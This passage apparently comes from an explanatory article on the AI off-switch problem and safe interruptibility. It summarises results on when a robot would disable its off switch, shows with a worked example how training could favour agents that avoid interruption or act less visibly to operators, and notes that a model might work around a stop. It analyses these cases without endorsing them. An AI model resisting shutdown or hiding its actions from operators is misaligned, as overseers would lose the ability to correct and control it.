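*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalizes this objection. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the human is irrational, has less reason to allow the stop, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

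A robot also becomes more certain as it learns. If its beliefs are wrong, more data may make it confident in the wrong answer, and it then has little reason to wait when the human most needs to stop it. The basic game assumes that waiting does no harm, but a car at 15 m/s travels 30 m while it waits two seconds for a human decision.

### Which results apply to present models

The proofs of safe interruptibility don't extend directly to large language models. They cover methods that store a separate value for each state and action and keep learning indefinitely. A language model's weights affect its behaviour in all situations, and developers train it on a limited number of runs.

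The bias could still occur. Suppose developers train an agent by scoring each run 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails or an operator stops it. One method completes the task in 90% of uninterrupted runs, but operators stop 30% of its runs, so its average score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Another method completes the task in only 70% of its runs, but operators never stop it, so it averages 0.7 and training favours it. The second method may be safer, or its actions may just be harder for operators to see.

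Developers could leave the stopped runs out of training, much as robot A discards some of its experiences. The first method would then score highest, at 0.9. But if operators stopped those runs because the agent was doing something dangerous, leaving them out would also remove the evidence against that behaviour. Developers would have to penalise the dangerous action separately, without penalising the stop.

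If the weights stay fixed during use, a stop can't bias the model unless developers later train it on records of that use. A model might still work around a stop because the stop conflicts with its instructions. Safe interruptibility concerns only what a system learns from interruptions, so it doesn't cover this case.

The off-switch game does consider planning, but it assumes the robot maximises what it believes the human wants. Engineers can't measure the probabilities a language model assigns to what its user wants, so they can't check whether the inequality holds. The game is therefore more useful for designing future systems than for predicting how present models behave.

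Mechanisms outside the model are easier to apply because they work the same way however the model was trained. An operator can prevent further transfers by withdrawing an agent's access to both banks, provided the agent has no other way to reach them, but someone else then has to return the missing $100.
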